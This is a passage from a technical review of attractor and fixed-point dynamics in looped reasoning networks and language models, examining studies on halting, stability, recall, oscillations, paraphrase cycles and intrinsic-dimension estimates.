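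Damping has two drawbacks. It raises an eigenvalue of 0.9 to 0.95, so motion that was already settling takes about twice as long to settle. It also acts regardless of whether the answer is right. If a fixed point that decodes to a wrong grid was unstable only because of a flip, damping can turn it into a spurious attractor.

FPRM starts with light damping and increases it when the residual has not improved for several steps. It halts when the residual falls below a tolerance or the step size becomes too small. The second condition can stop a run that has not converged, so halting doesn't prove that FPRM has reached a fixed point.

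With 7 million parameters, FPRM solved 94.2% of Sudoku-Extreme, compared with 74.7% for a TRM of the same size. Movahedi and colleagues also tested it on combining sequences of permutations of five objects. After training on sequences of length 32, FPRM reached 98.1% accuracy at length 128, while TRM reached 45.8%. Adding a layer that combines neighbouring tokens raised TRM's accuracy to 91.4%, so most of that gap had little to do with halting. FPRM used more steps on Sudokus with more empty cells and on longer sequences.

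When Park and Rusch tested the published FPRM model on Sudoku-Extreme, every run halted, but 8.9% halted on a wrong grid. They retrained FPRM from scratch and got 83.7% accuracy, so the published accuracy may depend on the training run.

### Why a stable fixed point can ignore the input

A loop can settle reliably and still be useless. The one-unit tanh network, for example, keeps only the sign of its starting value. The weights alone determine its fixed points, and the starting value only selects which one the network reaches.

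*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) shows that this is a general problem for networks that receive the input only as their starting state. For the final state to vary smoothly with the input, the fixed points would have to form a continuous line or surface, and the Jacobian at those points would need an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Under a mild assumption, almost no choice of weights meets this condition, which is also why exact line attractors are fragile.

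Such a network is also hard to train. Near the attractor of the tanh network, each step multiplies a small change by about 0.17. After ten steps, a change in the starting value has shrunk by a factor of roughly 60 million, so the gradient contains almost no information about how the output should depend on the input.

The remedy is to feed in the input again at every step, which Labovich calls *recall*. Suppose the input is a number c and the rule is

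x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + c

The slope is 0.5, so every run converges, and it converges to 2c wherever it starts. The network forgets its starting state but not its input. For many units, the sensitivity of the fixed point to the input x has the same form as its sensitivity to the weights:

dz\*/dx = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂x

This can be large even if the fixed point is stable.

Labovich tested this with small looped transformers on chess, Sudoku and prefix sums, in which the network computes running totals over a string of bits. On the harder test problems, the best network with recall beat the best one without it on every task. The difference was largest on prefix sums, where every configuration without recall scored 0% when trained on 32-bit strings and tested on 512-bit strings.

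By the theorem, the fixed points are isolated, but there can still be enough of them. Yang and colleagues' addition model receives the prompt only at the start, yet it settles and adds perfectly. It writes its answer one character at a time, so about a dozen attractors could be enough. Labovich's networks without recall also had some success on Sudoku and chess. The restriction to isolated fixed points matters most when there are many possible answers or when the test changes the size of the state, as it does with the longer bit strings.

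Labovich also found that recall works better when the state itself is normalised. The best model with this normalisation beat the best one without it by 13 percentage points on Sudoku and 4.5 on chess. Every converged Sudoku state that Labovich examined had eigenvalues below 1 in absolute value, and leaving the normalisation out of the calculation raised the largest eigenvalue substantially. Movahedi and colleagues got better results by using pre-norm and scaling the state down on every pass. Their pre-norm model kept improving for almost twice as much computation as their post-norm version. A loop therefore seems to need some way of limiting its state, such as normalising it or scaling it down on every pass.

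These conditions don't determine the size of a fixed point's basin. The state may never reach a fixed point, even if that point is stable, depends on the input and decodes to the right answer.

### Attractor Models and the solver that became unnecessary

*Solve the Loop* introduces language models whose predictions are defined as fixed points. An ordinary transformer, the backbone, first proposes an output for each token. A smaller network then refines the proposal, taking the original proposal as an input at every step. The fixed point is estimated with *Anderson acceleration*, which combines several recent states rather than simply repeating the update.

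The paper's experiments support Labovich's argument about recall. In a 60-million-parameter version, 99.7% of tokens converged within the step limit when the model added the proposal at every step. When it used the proposal only as the starting state, 12.4% converged, and perplexity rose from 34.05 to 51.92.

These Attractor Models predicted text better than ordinary transformers of the same size. With 770 million parameters, their perplexity was 12.09, compared with 13.08 for the transformer and 12.49 for Parcae, a conventional looped model. But after training, reading the prediction straight from the backbone's proposal worked nearly as well as refining the proposal with the solver first. Without refinement, the smallest model, with 140 million parameters, matched or beat a Parcae of the same size that used eight passes.

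*Solve the Loop* attributes this to training, which moves the proposal towards the fixed point the solver would have found. The fixed point is therefore useful as a training target. But because the trained model starts close to it, the model's predictions can't depend much on a long movement towards an attractor, even though the architecture is built around one. This result applies only to the language models.

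The name "Attractor Model" also implies that the fixed points are stable, which a solver can't establish just by finding them. A solver that searches for states with zero residual can find an unstable fixed point, as Sussillo and Barak's method does deliberately. *Solve the Loop* argues that training favours stable fixed points and shows trajectories that contract quickly, which is better evidence of stability than the solver's success.

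The paper reports that a separate puzzle model with 27 million parameters scored 91.4% on Sudoku-Extreme. Movahedi and colleagues reached only 71.4% when they tried to reproduce this result, so the higher figure needs independent confirmation.

### Ten networks with perfect accuracy

All these designs are meant to produce a particular kind of motion. Networks trained only for correct answers can differ in their motion even when they are otherwise alike. Kim (2026) studied this in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, using looped transformers small enough to analyse completely.

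Each network receives a number h, the evidence, and must report whether h is positive or negative. In some trials the evidence disappears partway through, so the network has to remember its decision. The training loss also penalizes states that keep moving. Kim trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and all ten reached an accuracy of 1.000 on new trials.

Kim then examined what happens to a stored decision as the evidence against it gets stronger. For example, a network might hold the decision "negative" while h becomes more and more positive. The ten networks fell into four groups, which Kim calls phases:

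- In five networks, the fixed point for the old decision met a saddle and both disappeared. This is a *fold*.
- In one, the fixed point remained but became unstable, and the state began to circulate around it. This is a *Neimark–Sacker* transition, in which a complex pair of eigenvalues reaches an absolute value of 1.
- One was "rigid": both decisions remained stable over the whole range of evidence tested.
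- Three were "monostable", with a single stable state instead of two.

The starting weights affected the phase more than the task did. In a separate set of 15 networks, Kim varied the share of trials in which the evidence disappeared, from 20% to 80%. The phase differed between starting weights at every setting, but changing the setting while keeping the starting weights changed the phase only twice. Eight of the ten networks were in their final phase early in training, by step 250, and the loss still fell by a factor of 4 to 24 after that.

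### How long a fold takes

Near a fold, the state changes much more slowly in one direction than in all the others, so a single number u is enough to describe the slow part of its motion. Let ε be the amount by which the evidence exceeds the threshold at which the fixed point disappears. The update is then approximately

u(t+1) = u(t) + gε + bu(t)²

where g and b are positive numbers that Kim computes from derivatives of the trained network.

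At a fixed point, gε + bu² = 0. Below the threshold, ε is negative and there are two solutions, u = ±√(g|ε|/b). The slope of the map is 1 + 2bu, so close to the threshold the negative solution is stable and the positive one is unstable. As the evidence gets stronger, the two solutions move toward each other and merge at ε = 0. Above the threshold, neither exists.

The state then moves forward by gε + bu² at every step. This is smallest at u = 0, where the fixed points merged, so the state slows down there although nothing holds it. The steps are small enough to treat time as continuous:

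du/dt = gε + bu²

The time to get from u = 0 to a state far away is the integral of 1/(gε + bu²) over u from 0 to infinity. Substituting u = s√(gε/b) turns this into 1/√(gbε) times the integral of 1/(1 + s²), which is π/2. The result is

τ = (π/2) / √(gbε)

The time is therefore proportional to ε^(−1/2), so a problem 100 times closer to the threshold takes 10 times as long. If g and b are both 1, a problem with ε = 0.0001 takes about 157 steps and one with ε = 0.000001 takes about 1,571.

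Kim tested the formula on seven fold networks and measured an exponent of −0.4997, with a standard deviation of 0.0092 between networks. A stricter test uses the slope λ at the stable fixed point an equal distance below the threshold, where 1 − λ = 2√(gbε). Multiplying 1 − λ by τ cancels g, b and ε and leaves π. The measured value was 3.146 ± 0.017. Any ordinary fold has these properties close enough to its threshold, so the agreement mainly confirms that Kim identified the folds correctly. It also shows that two derivatives of a trained network can predict its running time.

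The law also predicts what share of problems remain unfinished after N steps. A problem takes more than N steps if its ε is below a value proportional to 1/N². If the problems are spread evenly near the threshold, the unfinished share falls as 1/N², so doubling N divides it by four. In simulations of 84,000 problems, Kim predicted an unfinished share of 1% at one value of N and measured between 0.70% and 1.10%.

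The Neimark–Sacker network does not follow this law. Its fixed point became unstable at h = 0.0386, after which the state circulated with a period of about 42 steps. The state did not escape until h reached 0.0497. For values of h between these two, it was still circulating after 250,000 steps, so running the network for longer did not change the decision.

Kim's single-author study uses a toy task, with a single number as evidence and a yes-or-no answer, and the networks' states consist of 16 to 20 numbers. The detailed account of circulation comes from one network. Kim describes the task as requiring the networks to make and keep a decision, whereas the phases differ in how the networks abandon one. This may be why training did not determine the phase. In Turner and colleagues' recurrent networks, too, the solutions differed most where training did not test them.

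No one knows whether larger solvers have folds of this kind. Krishna and colleagues' results for TRM don't follow the 1/N² law across the whole puzzle set. If the law held from step 16 onwards, running the model 32 times as long would divide the unsolved share by about 1,000. In their attention model, that share fell only from 40.8% to 12.5%. Some of the puzzles could still follow the law, because it applies only to problems that pass through a fold, and only after enough steps.

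### Removing one oscillation

Park and Rusch tested whether an oscillation slows down larger solvers. They studied HRM and FPRM near fixed points that decode to correct solutions. There they split the displacement from the fixed point into two parts: u, the position along the slowest oscillation, and e, everything else. To a good approximation,

u(t+1) = Su(t)

e(t+1) = Ae(t) + Bu(t)

The oscillation evolves on its own, while the matrix B passes its motion on to the rest of the state.

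A made-up example with one number for each part shows the effect. Let S = −0.9, A = 0.5 and B = 1. Without the oscillation, e halves at every step, so from 1 it falls below 0.001 in 10 steps. If u also starts at 1, then

e(t) = 1.714 × 0.5^t − 0.714 × (−0.9)^t

The first term soon becomes negligible, but the second shrinks by only 10% per step, so e takes 63 steps to fall below 0.001 and stay there. Starting with u = 0.5 saves only seven steps, because a smaller oscillation still decays at the same rate. Only removing the oscillation completely brings the time back to 10 steps.

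Park and Rusch ran this experiment in the trained networks. When a run was close to its fixed point, they multiplied u by 1, 0.5 or 0 once, left e unchanged, and let the unmodified network continue. They had already used the Jacobian to predict how e would respond and how many steps the change would save.

The measured responses and savings were close to the predictions in both networks, although the oscillations were very different. FPRM's state flipped from side to side, with a median angle of 179.7° per step, while HRM's spiralled slowly, at 3.9°. This agreement is stronger evidence than a plot of a spiral, because the experiment changed only the suspected cause. The paper shows the agreement only in graphs and doesn't summarise the prediction errors.

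The oscillation caused only part of the delay. Factoring out its contribution reduced FPRM's median settling time from 218 to 162 layer computations, and HRM's from 768 to 672. Park and Rusch selected fixed points whose slowest mode was an oscillation, so these figures don't describe every run. Because the states were already close to a correct solution, the experiment explains how long the state takes to settle, which may be well after the answer has appeared.

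Earlier in the run, the oscillation may be useful. In a second experiment, Park and Rusch halved FPRM's movement along the flipping direction at every step. When they started before the decoded answer had stabilised, final accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 13.1). Removing the same amount of movement in another direction lowered accuracy by 1.1 points (0 to 2.8). Halving the flipping movement only after the answer had stabilised did not lower accuracy. The first two intervals overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the flip matters more than other movement.

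FPRM's own damping generally improves its accuracy, but this damping increases only when the residual stops improving. Whether damping helps may therefore depend on when it begins.

Because some motion may be needed, Park and Rusch designed the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR), whose state can keep moving without affecting its answer. QRR groups each token's numbers into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. By design, rotating all of a token's pairs by the same angle changes neither the decoded answer nor the rest of the computation. QRR halts when successive states differ only by these rotations. It solved 97.9% of Sudoku-Extreme and halted after a median of 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM. Of the runs that halted, 0.1% had a wrong answer.

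### What accuracy leaves undetermined

Two altered versions of QRR show that a model can score well without settling and can settle on a wrong answer. In one, all the tokens shared one rotation angle. It solved 91.3% of the puzzles but never met its halting condition. In the other, Park and Rusch replaced the main network with FPRM's and kept QRR's momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Every run halted, 23.0% of them on a wrong answer.

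Accuracy at one number of passes doesn't determine accuracy at another either. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Ouro's average accuracy at four passes but lowered it at eight. A comparison at four passes alone would therefore favor the fine-tuned model, even though it deteriorates faster.

Kim's networks show that even a perfect score isn't enough to identify the type of motion. A trajectory that is slowly passing the remains of a fold will finish given enough steps. If it is circling an unstable fixed point, more steps may not help. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to follow individual runs, compute how the eigenvalues change with the input, or perturb the state and watch how it responds. As an easy first test for existing looped models, Kim suggests recording how many steps each problem takes and checking whether the share still unfinished after N steps falls as 1/N².

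## Attractors in ordinary language models

The definition of an attractor fits looped models well but ordinary language models poorly. Each layer of an ordinary model applies a different function, and although the model uses the same weights for every token, it is unclear what to count as the state.

### What the state would have to be

A language model uses earlier tokens as well as the newest one, so the newest token's hidden state in the last layer doesn't fully describe the system's state. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) conclude from experiments on a small language model that a single hidden state can't adequately represent the system. They compare language models to delay systems, whose next state depends on a stretch of their past.

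Taking the whole text as the state solves this problem, but the text gets longer with every token, so no state can recur and the system has no fixed points or cycles.

Fixing the length of the text makes recurrence possible again. Suppose a model reads only the last 1,000 tokens and always chooses the most probable next token. Each window of 1,000 tokens then determines the next one. The number of windows is finite, so every run must eventually return to a window it has already visited, and from then on it repeats itself forever. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of windows is

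50,000^1000 ≈ 10^4699

If the next window were a random function of the present one, a run would typically produce about 10^2350 tokens before a window repeated. Real models can start repeating themselves much sooner, but the guarantee of an eventual loop can't be used to predict when. Most programs choose tokens partly at random, so the text can leave a loop by chance and the guarantee no longer holds.

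Studies that report attractors in ordinary language models therefore track only a part or a summary of the state.

### Do the layers pull prompts towards concepts?

*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* follows the hidden states of prompts through the layers, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. A question about Gandalf and a question about Mount Doom share few words, but their hidden states are close together at layer 24. The paper defines a concept's attractor as the average hidden state of its prompts at the layer where the concepts are most distinct. To find that layer, it takes the average distance between the concepts' averages, subtracts the average distance from a prompt to its own concept's average, and chooses the layer where the result is largest. This is layer 24 for fictional worlds, 19 for programming languages and 18 for works of literature.

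These averages contain information about the concepts. When the model's output layer converts the average for Harry Potter into tokens, the top ones include "wizard", "Hogwarts" and the pound sign. But any group of prompts has an average, and choosing the most favourable layer makes the clusters look as distinct as possible. The states also keep moving after that layer. The works of literature are most distinct little more than halfway through Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, which is odd if their states have reached an attractor.

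The paper supports the dynamical interpretation by fitting a map to each concept:

φ(v) = Mv + t

Applying φ several times should carry the prompts from their starting states, before the first layer, to their states at the attractor layer. The fitting procedure requires M to shrink all distances, so φ has an attracting fixed point whatever the data look like. There is also always a trivial solution in which M is 0 and t is the concept's average, so φ sends every prompt straight to the average, with an error equal to the spread of the cluster. A fitted map is therefore informative only if it predicts individual prompts' positions better than their average does. The paper also fits a different map to each concept, whereas the model sends all prompts through the same layers.

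The interventions are more informative. In Llama 2, subtracting the average hidden state of toxic comments from every token's hidden state at layer 16 lowered the toxicity score of the generated text from 71.6 to 37.7. Another steering method lowered it to 39.5, and a form of fine-tuning lowered it to 49.9. Word overlap, a rough measure of whether the text kept its content, fell from 73.2 to 61.3, compared with 66.0 for the other steering method. In another experiment, adding the average hidden state for a programming language made Llama 3.1 translate code into that language without an instruction to do so.

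The averages affect what the model writes, but this isn't evidence that they attract nearby states. If the later layers pulled a displaced state back, steering would tend to fail. Steering works, so the displacement either persisted or was large enough to move the state into another basin. Gradually increasing the displacement could distinguish these possibilities, because crossing into another basin should produce a sudden change at some threshold.

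Jaca and colleagues slightly shifted the state of a single token and measured how the displacement changed through the layers of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then repeated the analysis on a second model. The displacement grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, its size was proportional to the size of the initial shift. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* that layers act as contractive mappings, at least as a general description. Prompts on the same subject may still move closer together, since they differ by much more than a small shift in one token.

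### Why attention can make tokens cluster

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues present a separate theory in *A mathematical perspective on transformers*, which treats self-attention as a coupling between the states of the tokens within one prompt. A small example shows how such a coupling can make those states cluster.

Let two tokens be points on a circle of radius 1, at right angles to each other as seen from the centre. At every step, each token adds the output of attention to its state, and a normalisation step rescales the result to length 1. The query, key and value are plain copies of the state. If θ is the angle between the tokens, each token gives itself the attention weight

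p = e / (e + e^(cos θ))

and gives the other token the rest. At 90° these weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so each token moves a little towards the other. The angle between them shrinks to 72°, 52°, 32°, 18° and 9°, and after that it roughly halves at every step. The two tokens end up at the same point.

This outcome depends on using the same matrices at every step, as a looped model would, and on leaving out the feed-forward network that follows attention in each layer. It also depends on the value matrix. If the values are the negatives of the states, the first token's new state points along x₁ − x₂ and the second's along x₂ − x₁, so the tokens jump to opposite sides of the circle in one step and stay there.

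Repeated attention over fixed patterns is retrieval in a modern Hopfield network. *Basin-Preserving Discretizations of Modern Hopfield Retrieval Dynamics* (2026) proves that part of each pattern's basin of attraction remains under a family of step rules. That result doesn't carry over to an ordinary transformer, because the patterns and matrices change from layer to layer. Complete clustering would also be useless in a language model, because if all tokens had the same final state, the model would make the same prediction after every one of them.

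### Regimes in a chain of thought

*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* looks for attractors in how a model's hidden state changes as it generates text. It tracks the last layer's hidden state at the end of each sentence, in about 9,800 runs of eight models on standard question sets. It reduces each state to 40 numbers, which capture about half the variance, and tries to predict the next state from the current one.

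A single linear rule predicted about 51% of the variance in the next state. Its errors formed several clusters, so the researchers fitted a model that switches between four regimes, each with its own linear rule and noise. This model predicted about 68% of the variance on new runs. The fitted rules are partly specific to the language model that produced the text. Rules fitted to Llama-2-70B on school mathematics problems predicted 73% of the variance for that model and task, 65% for the same model on another task, and 48% for Mistral-7B on the original task.

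The paper interprets the clusters as signs of several basins, by analogy with a particle that moves among the valleys of an energy landscape. But the clusters are in the prediction errors, which describe how the state moves rather than where it settles. If a number goes up by either 1 or 5 at random at each step, the errors of the best single prediction form two tight clusters, yet the number grows forever and has no attractor.

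The data are also poorly suited to finding attractors. The 9,800 runs contain about 40,000 steps between sentences, or roughly four per run, which gives a state little time to settle. The researchers discarded the smallest steps as noise, but a settling state moves in smaller and smaller steps, so this filter removes the evidence that would best support their interpretation.

A second experiment in the paper used longer runs, of about 50 sentences, and prompts that contained misinformation. After each sentence, the researchers asked the model whether the false claim was true and turned its answer into a score from 0 (rejection) to 1 (acceptance). Most runs either stayed near 0 or moved sharply towards 1. A switching model with three regimes predicted whether a run would end in rejection or acceptance with 88% accuracy for Llama-2-70B and 85% for Gemma-7B. The accuracy of simpler models is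 52% to 68% in the paper's table but 62% to 78% in its text.

The two preferred outcomes persist for many sentences, as one would expect from two basins. However, the misinformation stays in the context, along with any text the model has already generated in support of it, and the model processes all of this again at every token. The belief may persist only because its cause is still present. Khona and Fiete's invariance criterion suggests testing this by deleting the misleading sentences partway through and checking whether the score stays near 1.

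### Sensitivity to tiny changes

Where that study looks for stability, Jaca and colleagues look for chaos. In a chaotic system, the distance δ between two nearby trajectories at first grows exponentially:

δ(t) ≈ δ(0) e^(λt)

A positive *Lyapunov exponent* (λ) is the usual sign of chaos. The researchers made tiny random changes to the numerical form of a prompt, ran the 1.5-billion-parameter model, always choosing the most probable token, and compared the hidden states of the newest tokens.

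In about 90% of the pairs, both runs produced the same tokens at first, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes even shrank. Then one run produced a different token, and the two separated almost immediately. The exponential formula fitted this pattern badly, so the researchers also measured sensitivity by the number of tokens before the first difference.

Choosing the most probable token works like rounding. If the two best candidates have scores of 2.000 and 1.999, raising the second by 0.002 reverses their order. Two runs that differ only by that amount then continue from different texts, which affects everything that follows. The model is therefore sensitive to tiny changes, but the runs separate suddenly because a threshold is crossed, which doesn't require the difference between them to grow steadily and exponentially.

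The early part of these runs also shows why the newest hidden state isn't the whole state. Two runs can have almost the same newest hidden state and still diverge later, because the change to the prompt survives in the states of earlier tokens. Jaca and colleagues confirmed this by limiting how far back the model could attend. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never separated. With a very short window they separated almost immediately, and with a long one after a delay. At intermediate lengths, the runs stayed together until identical new tokens had filled the window and the altered prompt had left it, after which no difference between them remained.

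The paper describes its results as evidence for the possibility of chaos. It notes that trajectories stay bounded while nearby ones separate, as on a chaotic attractor. But normalisation keeps the states bounded, and the main distance measure depends only on the angle between two states, so it can't exceed 2. An attractor also has to draw in states from outside it, but the experiments mostly measure how runs separate, so they are better evidence of sensitivity than of an attractor.

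### Latent steps in CODI and COCONUT

Some language models replace the written chain of thought with *latent steps*, in which the model feeds its last hidden state back as its next input instead of choosing a token. This removes the rounding to a token and the random choice of token. The context still grows, because earlier latent steps stay in it and the model can read them.

*Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods of training such models. COCONUT gradually replaces written reasoning steps with latent ones. CODI trains the model to match a teacher that writes out its reasoning. Both models use GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and take six latent steps before answering. The researchers recorded these steps for 8,792 school mathematics problems.

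Their main measure of stability compares the lengths of successive steps:

λ(t) = log(|z(t+1) − z(t)| / |z(t) − z(t−1)|)

The paper calls this a surrogate for Lyapunov sensitivity. It is negative when the steps get shorter and positive when they get longer. It was negative throughout for CODI. For COCONUT it had a sharp positive peak in the middle, which disappeared in a version trained with extra supervision linking each latent step to a written one. The paper concludes that CODI behaves as a stable attractor and COCONUT as an unstable, expanding system.

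In a network with one unit, this ratio is close to the slope of the update map. A GPT-2 state has 768 numbers, so the ratio measures growth only in the direction the state is moving and can miss large growth in other directions. For example, at solved states in Krishna and colleagues' puzzle solver, displacements shrank along the direction of motion but grew greatly in another direction.

Six states also give only five steps and four ratios between successive steps. CODI's successive steps pointed in roughly opposite directions, and its states formed two groups. This could mean that the state flips from side to side as it settles, or that it alternates between the two groups indefinitely, but six states are too few to tell.

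The other evidence is mixed. In one two-dimensional projection, COCONUT's states spread out over successive steps, but in another its final states gather in a single small region. The paper's discussion associates shorter paths with correct answers in CODI, but its appendix reports slightly longer paths for correct runs in both models.

A more direct test added random noise to the inputs and measured how far the latent states moved. Relative to the size of its states, COCONUT (in the version with extra supervision) moved further than CODI at every noise level. But the researchers note that COCONUT's states are smaller, so the same absolute change looks larger. Input noise also changes the problem the model reads at every step, so this test differs from displacing the state once and watching whether it returns. The two models' states probably do move differently, but these measurements aren't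 enough to justify the labels "stable" and "expanding".

### When the energy comes from the output

*Reasoning as Attractor Dynamics* (Awadhiya, 2026), a workshop paper, places the attractors in the model's output probabilities. It proposes that correct chains of reasoning lie in deep, wide basins and hallucinations in sharp, unstable ones. The method samples several solutions to a problem, calculates an energy E for each from its entropy (a measure of uncertainty), and weights each in proportion to e^(−βE). On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 from 84.7% to 90.1%.

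Suppose three of five sampled solutions give the answer 18 and each have an energy of 2, while the other two give 20 and each have an energy of 1. With β = 1, the total weights are 0.41 for 18 and 0.74 for 20, so the method chooses 20. With β = 0, energy has no effect, and the method becomes a majority vote that chooses 18.

Majority votes often improve accuracy by themselves, so a fair test would compare the energy-weighted choice with a plain vote over the same samples. If 84.7% is the accuracy of a single answer, some or all of the gain could come from taking more samples.

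Even a clear advantage over voting would be little evidence about hidden states. It would show that correct solutions have lower energy, but any useful measure of confidence would also separate correct solutions from incorrect ones. The form e^(−βE) doesn't add a physical claim, because one can write any set of positive weights this way by choosing E. The model writes each solution in the ordinary way and a separate program compares them afterwards, so no state moves toward lower energy during the procedure.

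*Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (Johansson, 2026) describes a model that learns an energy function over sequences of latent states and uses gradient descent to change the whole sequence to lower its energy. Awadhiya's claim about wide and narrow basins would need a comparable link between the basins and how the model's states change. One test would be to displace the hidden states partway through correct and incorrect solutions and check whether the correct ones recover from larger displacements.

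### Loops that pass through text

The definition of an attractor fits much better when a program repeatedly gives a model its own finished output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, a different team from the designers of HRM, asked models to paraphrase a text, then to paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. Each round starts from the latest version only:

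T(n+1) = P(T(n))

The state is now a complete text, and the map P consists of the model, the instruction and the rule for choosing an output. In this case the rule was to generate ten candidates in each round and keep the most probable one.

Most texts came to resemble the version from two rounds earlier, rather than drifting steadily away from the original wording. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, alternated between calling the filibuster "a safeguard" and "a protection", and it also made and then reversed other small changes.

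To measure this, Wang and colleagues counted the single-character edits needed to turn each version into the one from two rounds before, scaled the counts to between 0 and 1, and subtracted their average from 1. A perfect two-step cycle scores 1. On English sentences, six models scored from 0.60 (Llama3-70B) to 0.86 (Qwen2.5-7B), so the cycles were approximate. A text that never changed would also score 1, but comparisons of every pair of rounds showed that the odd-numbered and even-numbered versions formed two separate groups.

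A simplified model shows why two-step cycles are likely. Suppose that a sentence has a finite number of possible versions, and let s(A, B) measure how readily the language model rewrites A as B. Assume that this score is symmetric, so s(A, B) = s(B, A), and that the program always moves to the highest-scoring version other than the current one. After moving from A to B, the program can return to A with the same score, so its next move scores at least as high as the last. If there are no ties, the score rises with each move until the program returns to the version it just left. The score can't rise forever because the number of versions is finite, so the text ends up alternating between two versions.

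Here −s(A, B), where B is the version that follows A, never rises, so it is an energy function in the strict sense. Symmetry still allows a two-step cycle, as in a Hopfield network whose units all update at once. Wang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the symmetry assumption is wrong at first but becomes more accurate. In the early rounds, a version was much harder to predict from its successor than the successor was from it, but this difference soon disappeared and both became easier to predict.

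The cycles also persisted when the researchers changed the map, either by picking one of four instructions at random in each round or by alternating among four models. More random sampling made the versions differ more but did not remove the pattern. Other reversible tasks gave similar scores, from 0.65 for changing the style to 0.87 for translating back and forth. The translation result is less surprising because the loop alternates between two languages. It mainly shows that the text in each language soon stops changing much.

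When a model repeatedly paraphrases its own output, different starting texts settle into cycles, and the cycles survive disturbance. This is better evidence of attraction than most of the hidden-state studies offer. But the attractor is a property of the model and the paraphrasing loop together, so a different instruction or selection rule could change it without changing the model's weights. A model that paraphrases a sentence only once never goes through the cycle, and the cycle isn't evidence of how the model's hidden states move while it writes.

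Two copies of a model in conversation form another loop of this kind. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, published in May 2025, reports that such conversations repeatedly drifted towards the same end state, in which the copies expressed gratitude and discussed spiritual themes. Unlike the paraphrasing loop, a conversation keeps its earlier turns in the context, so a shared tone might persist because both copies keep reading it. A researcher could test this by having one copy change the subject and then deleting the earlier turns. If the conversation still returned to the same themes, the attraction would have to come from the models and how they respond to each other, not from the accumulated text.

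## Manifolds that carry a computation

If a network stores a quantity as a position on a curve, and later layers read that position and combine it with another, the curve is part of the computation, whether or not displaced states return to it. To show this, researchers have to find the curve, work out which quantity it encodes, and trace how later layers use it.

### Measuring the dimension of a set of states

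The usual first step is *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the direction in which the recorded states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the principal components. If a few of them account for nearly all the variation, the states lie close to a flat subspace with that many dimensions. PCA overestimates the intrinsic dimension of anything curved. For example, points on a circle need two components, although a single angle locates each point.

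The *two-nearest-neighbour* method copes better with curvature because it looks only at each point's immediate surroundings. Facco and colleagues introduced it in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018). For each point, it uses the distance r1 to the nearest other point and the distance r2 to the second nearest. Suppose that the points nearby are spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface, at least out to distance r2. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere within that distance. The volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius, so the nearest neighbour lies within r2/μ of the centre with probability μ^(−d). In other words,

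P(r2/r1 > μ) = μ^(−d)

For points on a line, the second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest in half of all cases. In ten dimensions, this happens in about one case in 1,000.

*Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) gives the corresponding probability density, dμ^(−d−1). With N points, the logarithm of the likelihood is therefore N ln d − (d + 1) Σ ln(r2/r1), which is greatest when

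d = N / Σ ln(r2/r1)

Suppose five points have the ratios 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7 and 3.0. Their logarithms add up to 2.24, so the estimated dimension is 5/2.24, or about 2.2. Changing the last ratio to 2.0 would raise the estimate to 2.7, so five points are too few. If the ratios are independent, the random error is roughly d/√N, or about 0.06 for 1,000 points on a two-dimensional surface. Many programs apply the same principle by fitting a straight line to the ratios instead of using this formula. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ranks the method among the best of those that treat a manifold as locally flat.

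Noise causes a different problem, which more data can make worse. Points scattered through a wire one millimetre thick look one-dimensional if neighbouring points are ten centimetres apart. With enough points that neighbours are a hundredth of a millimetre apart, they look three-dimensional. The estimate therefore depends on the scale of the distances. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, extend the method to more distant neighbours, which makes it less sensitive to noise and shows how the estimate changes with scale.

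### What a low dimension leaves open

Language models' states often have a low intrinsic dimension. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) estimates it at 1–3% of the full width in six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. For a state of 768 numbers, that is about 8 to 23 dimensions.

Such a figure doesn't show which computation the network performs. Suppose a fixed random matrix turns two numbers, a and b, into a state of 1,000 numbers. The states lie on the same two-dimensional plane whether later layers add a and b, multiply them or ignore them.

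The formula also returns a number for any set of points, even if they don't form a manifold. Mabrok cites statistical tests by Robinson and colleagues in which the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer did not behave like a manifold. Claims about a "reasoning manifold" that rest mainly on dimension estimates have both weaknesses.

### Days of the week on a circle

A circle suits quantities that repeat. If Monday is at 0° and each later day is 360°/7, or about 51.4°, further round, adding days is a rotation. Tuesday is at 51.4°, and adding four days rotates it by 205.7° to 257.1°, which is Saturday. Friday plus four days is at 411.4°, the same direction as 51.4°, so the answer is Tuesday. If the days were on a straight line from 0 to 6, the network would need an extra step to subtract 7 whenever the sum passed 6.

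The coordinates of a day at angle θ change as follows when it rotates by φ:

cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ

sin(θ + φ) = sin θ cos φ + cos θ sin φ

If the number of days is fixed, cos φ and sin φ are constants, so one matrix can do the whole calculation. If it varies, the network has to multiply the day's coordinates by the duration's coordinates.

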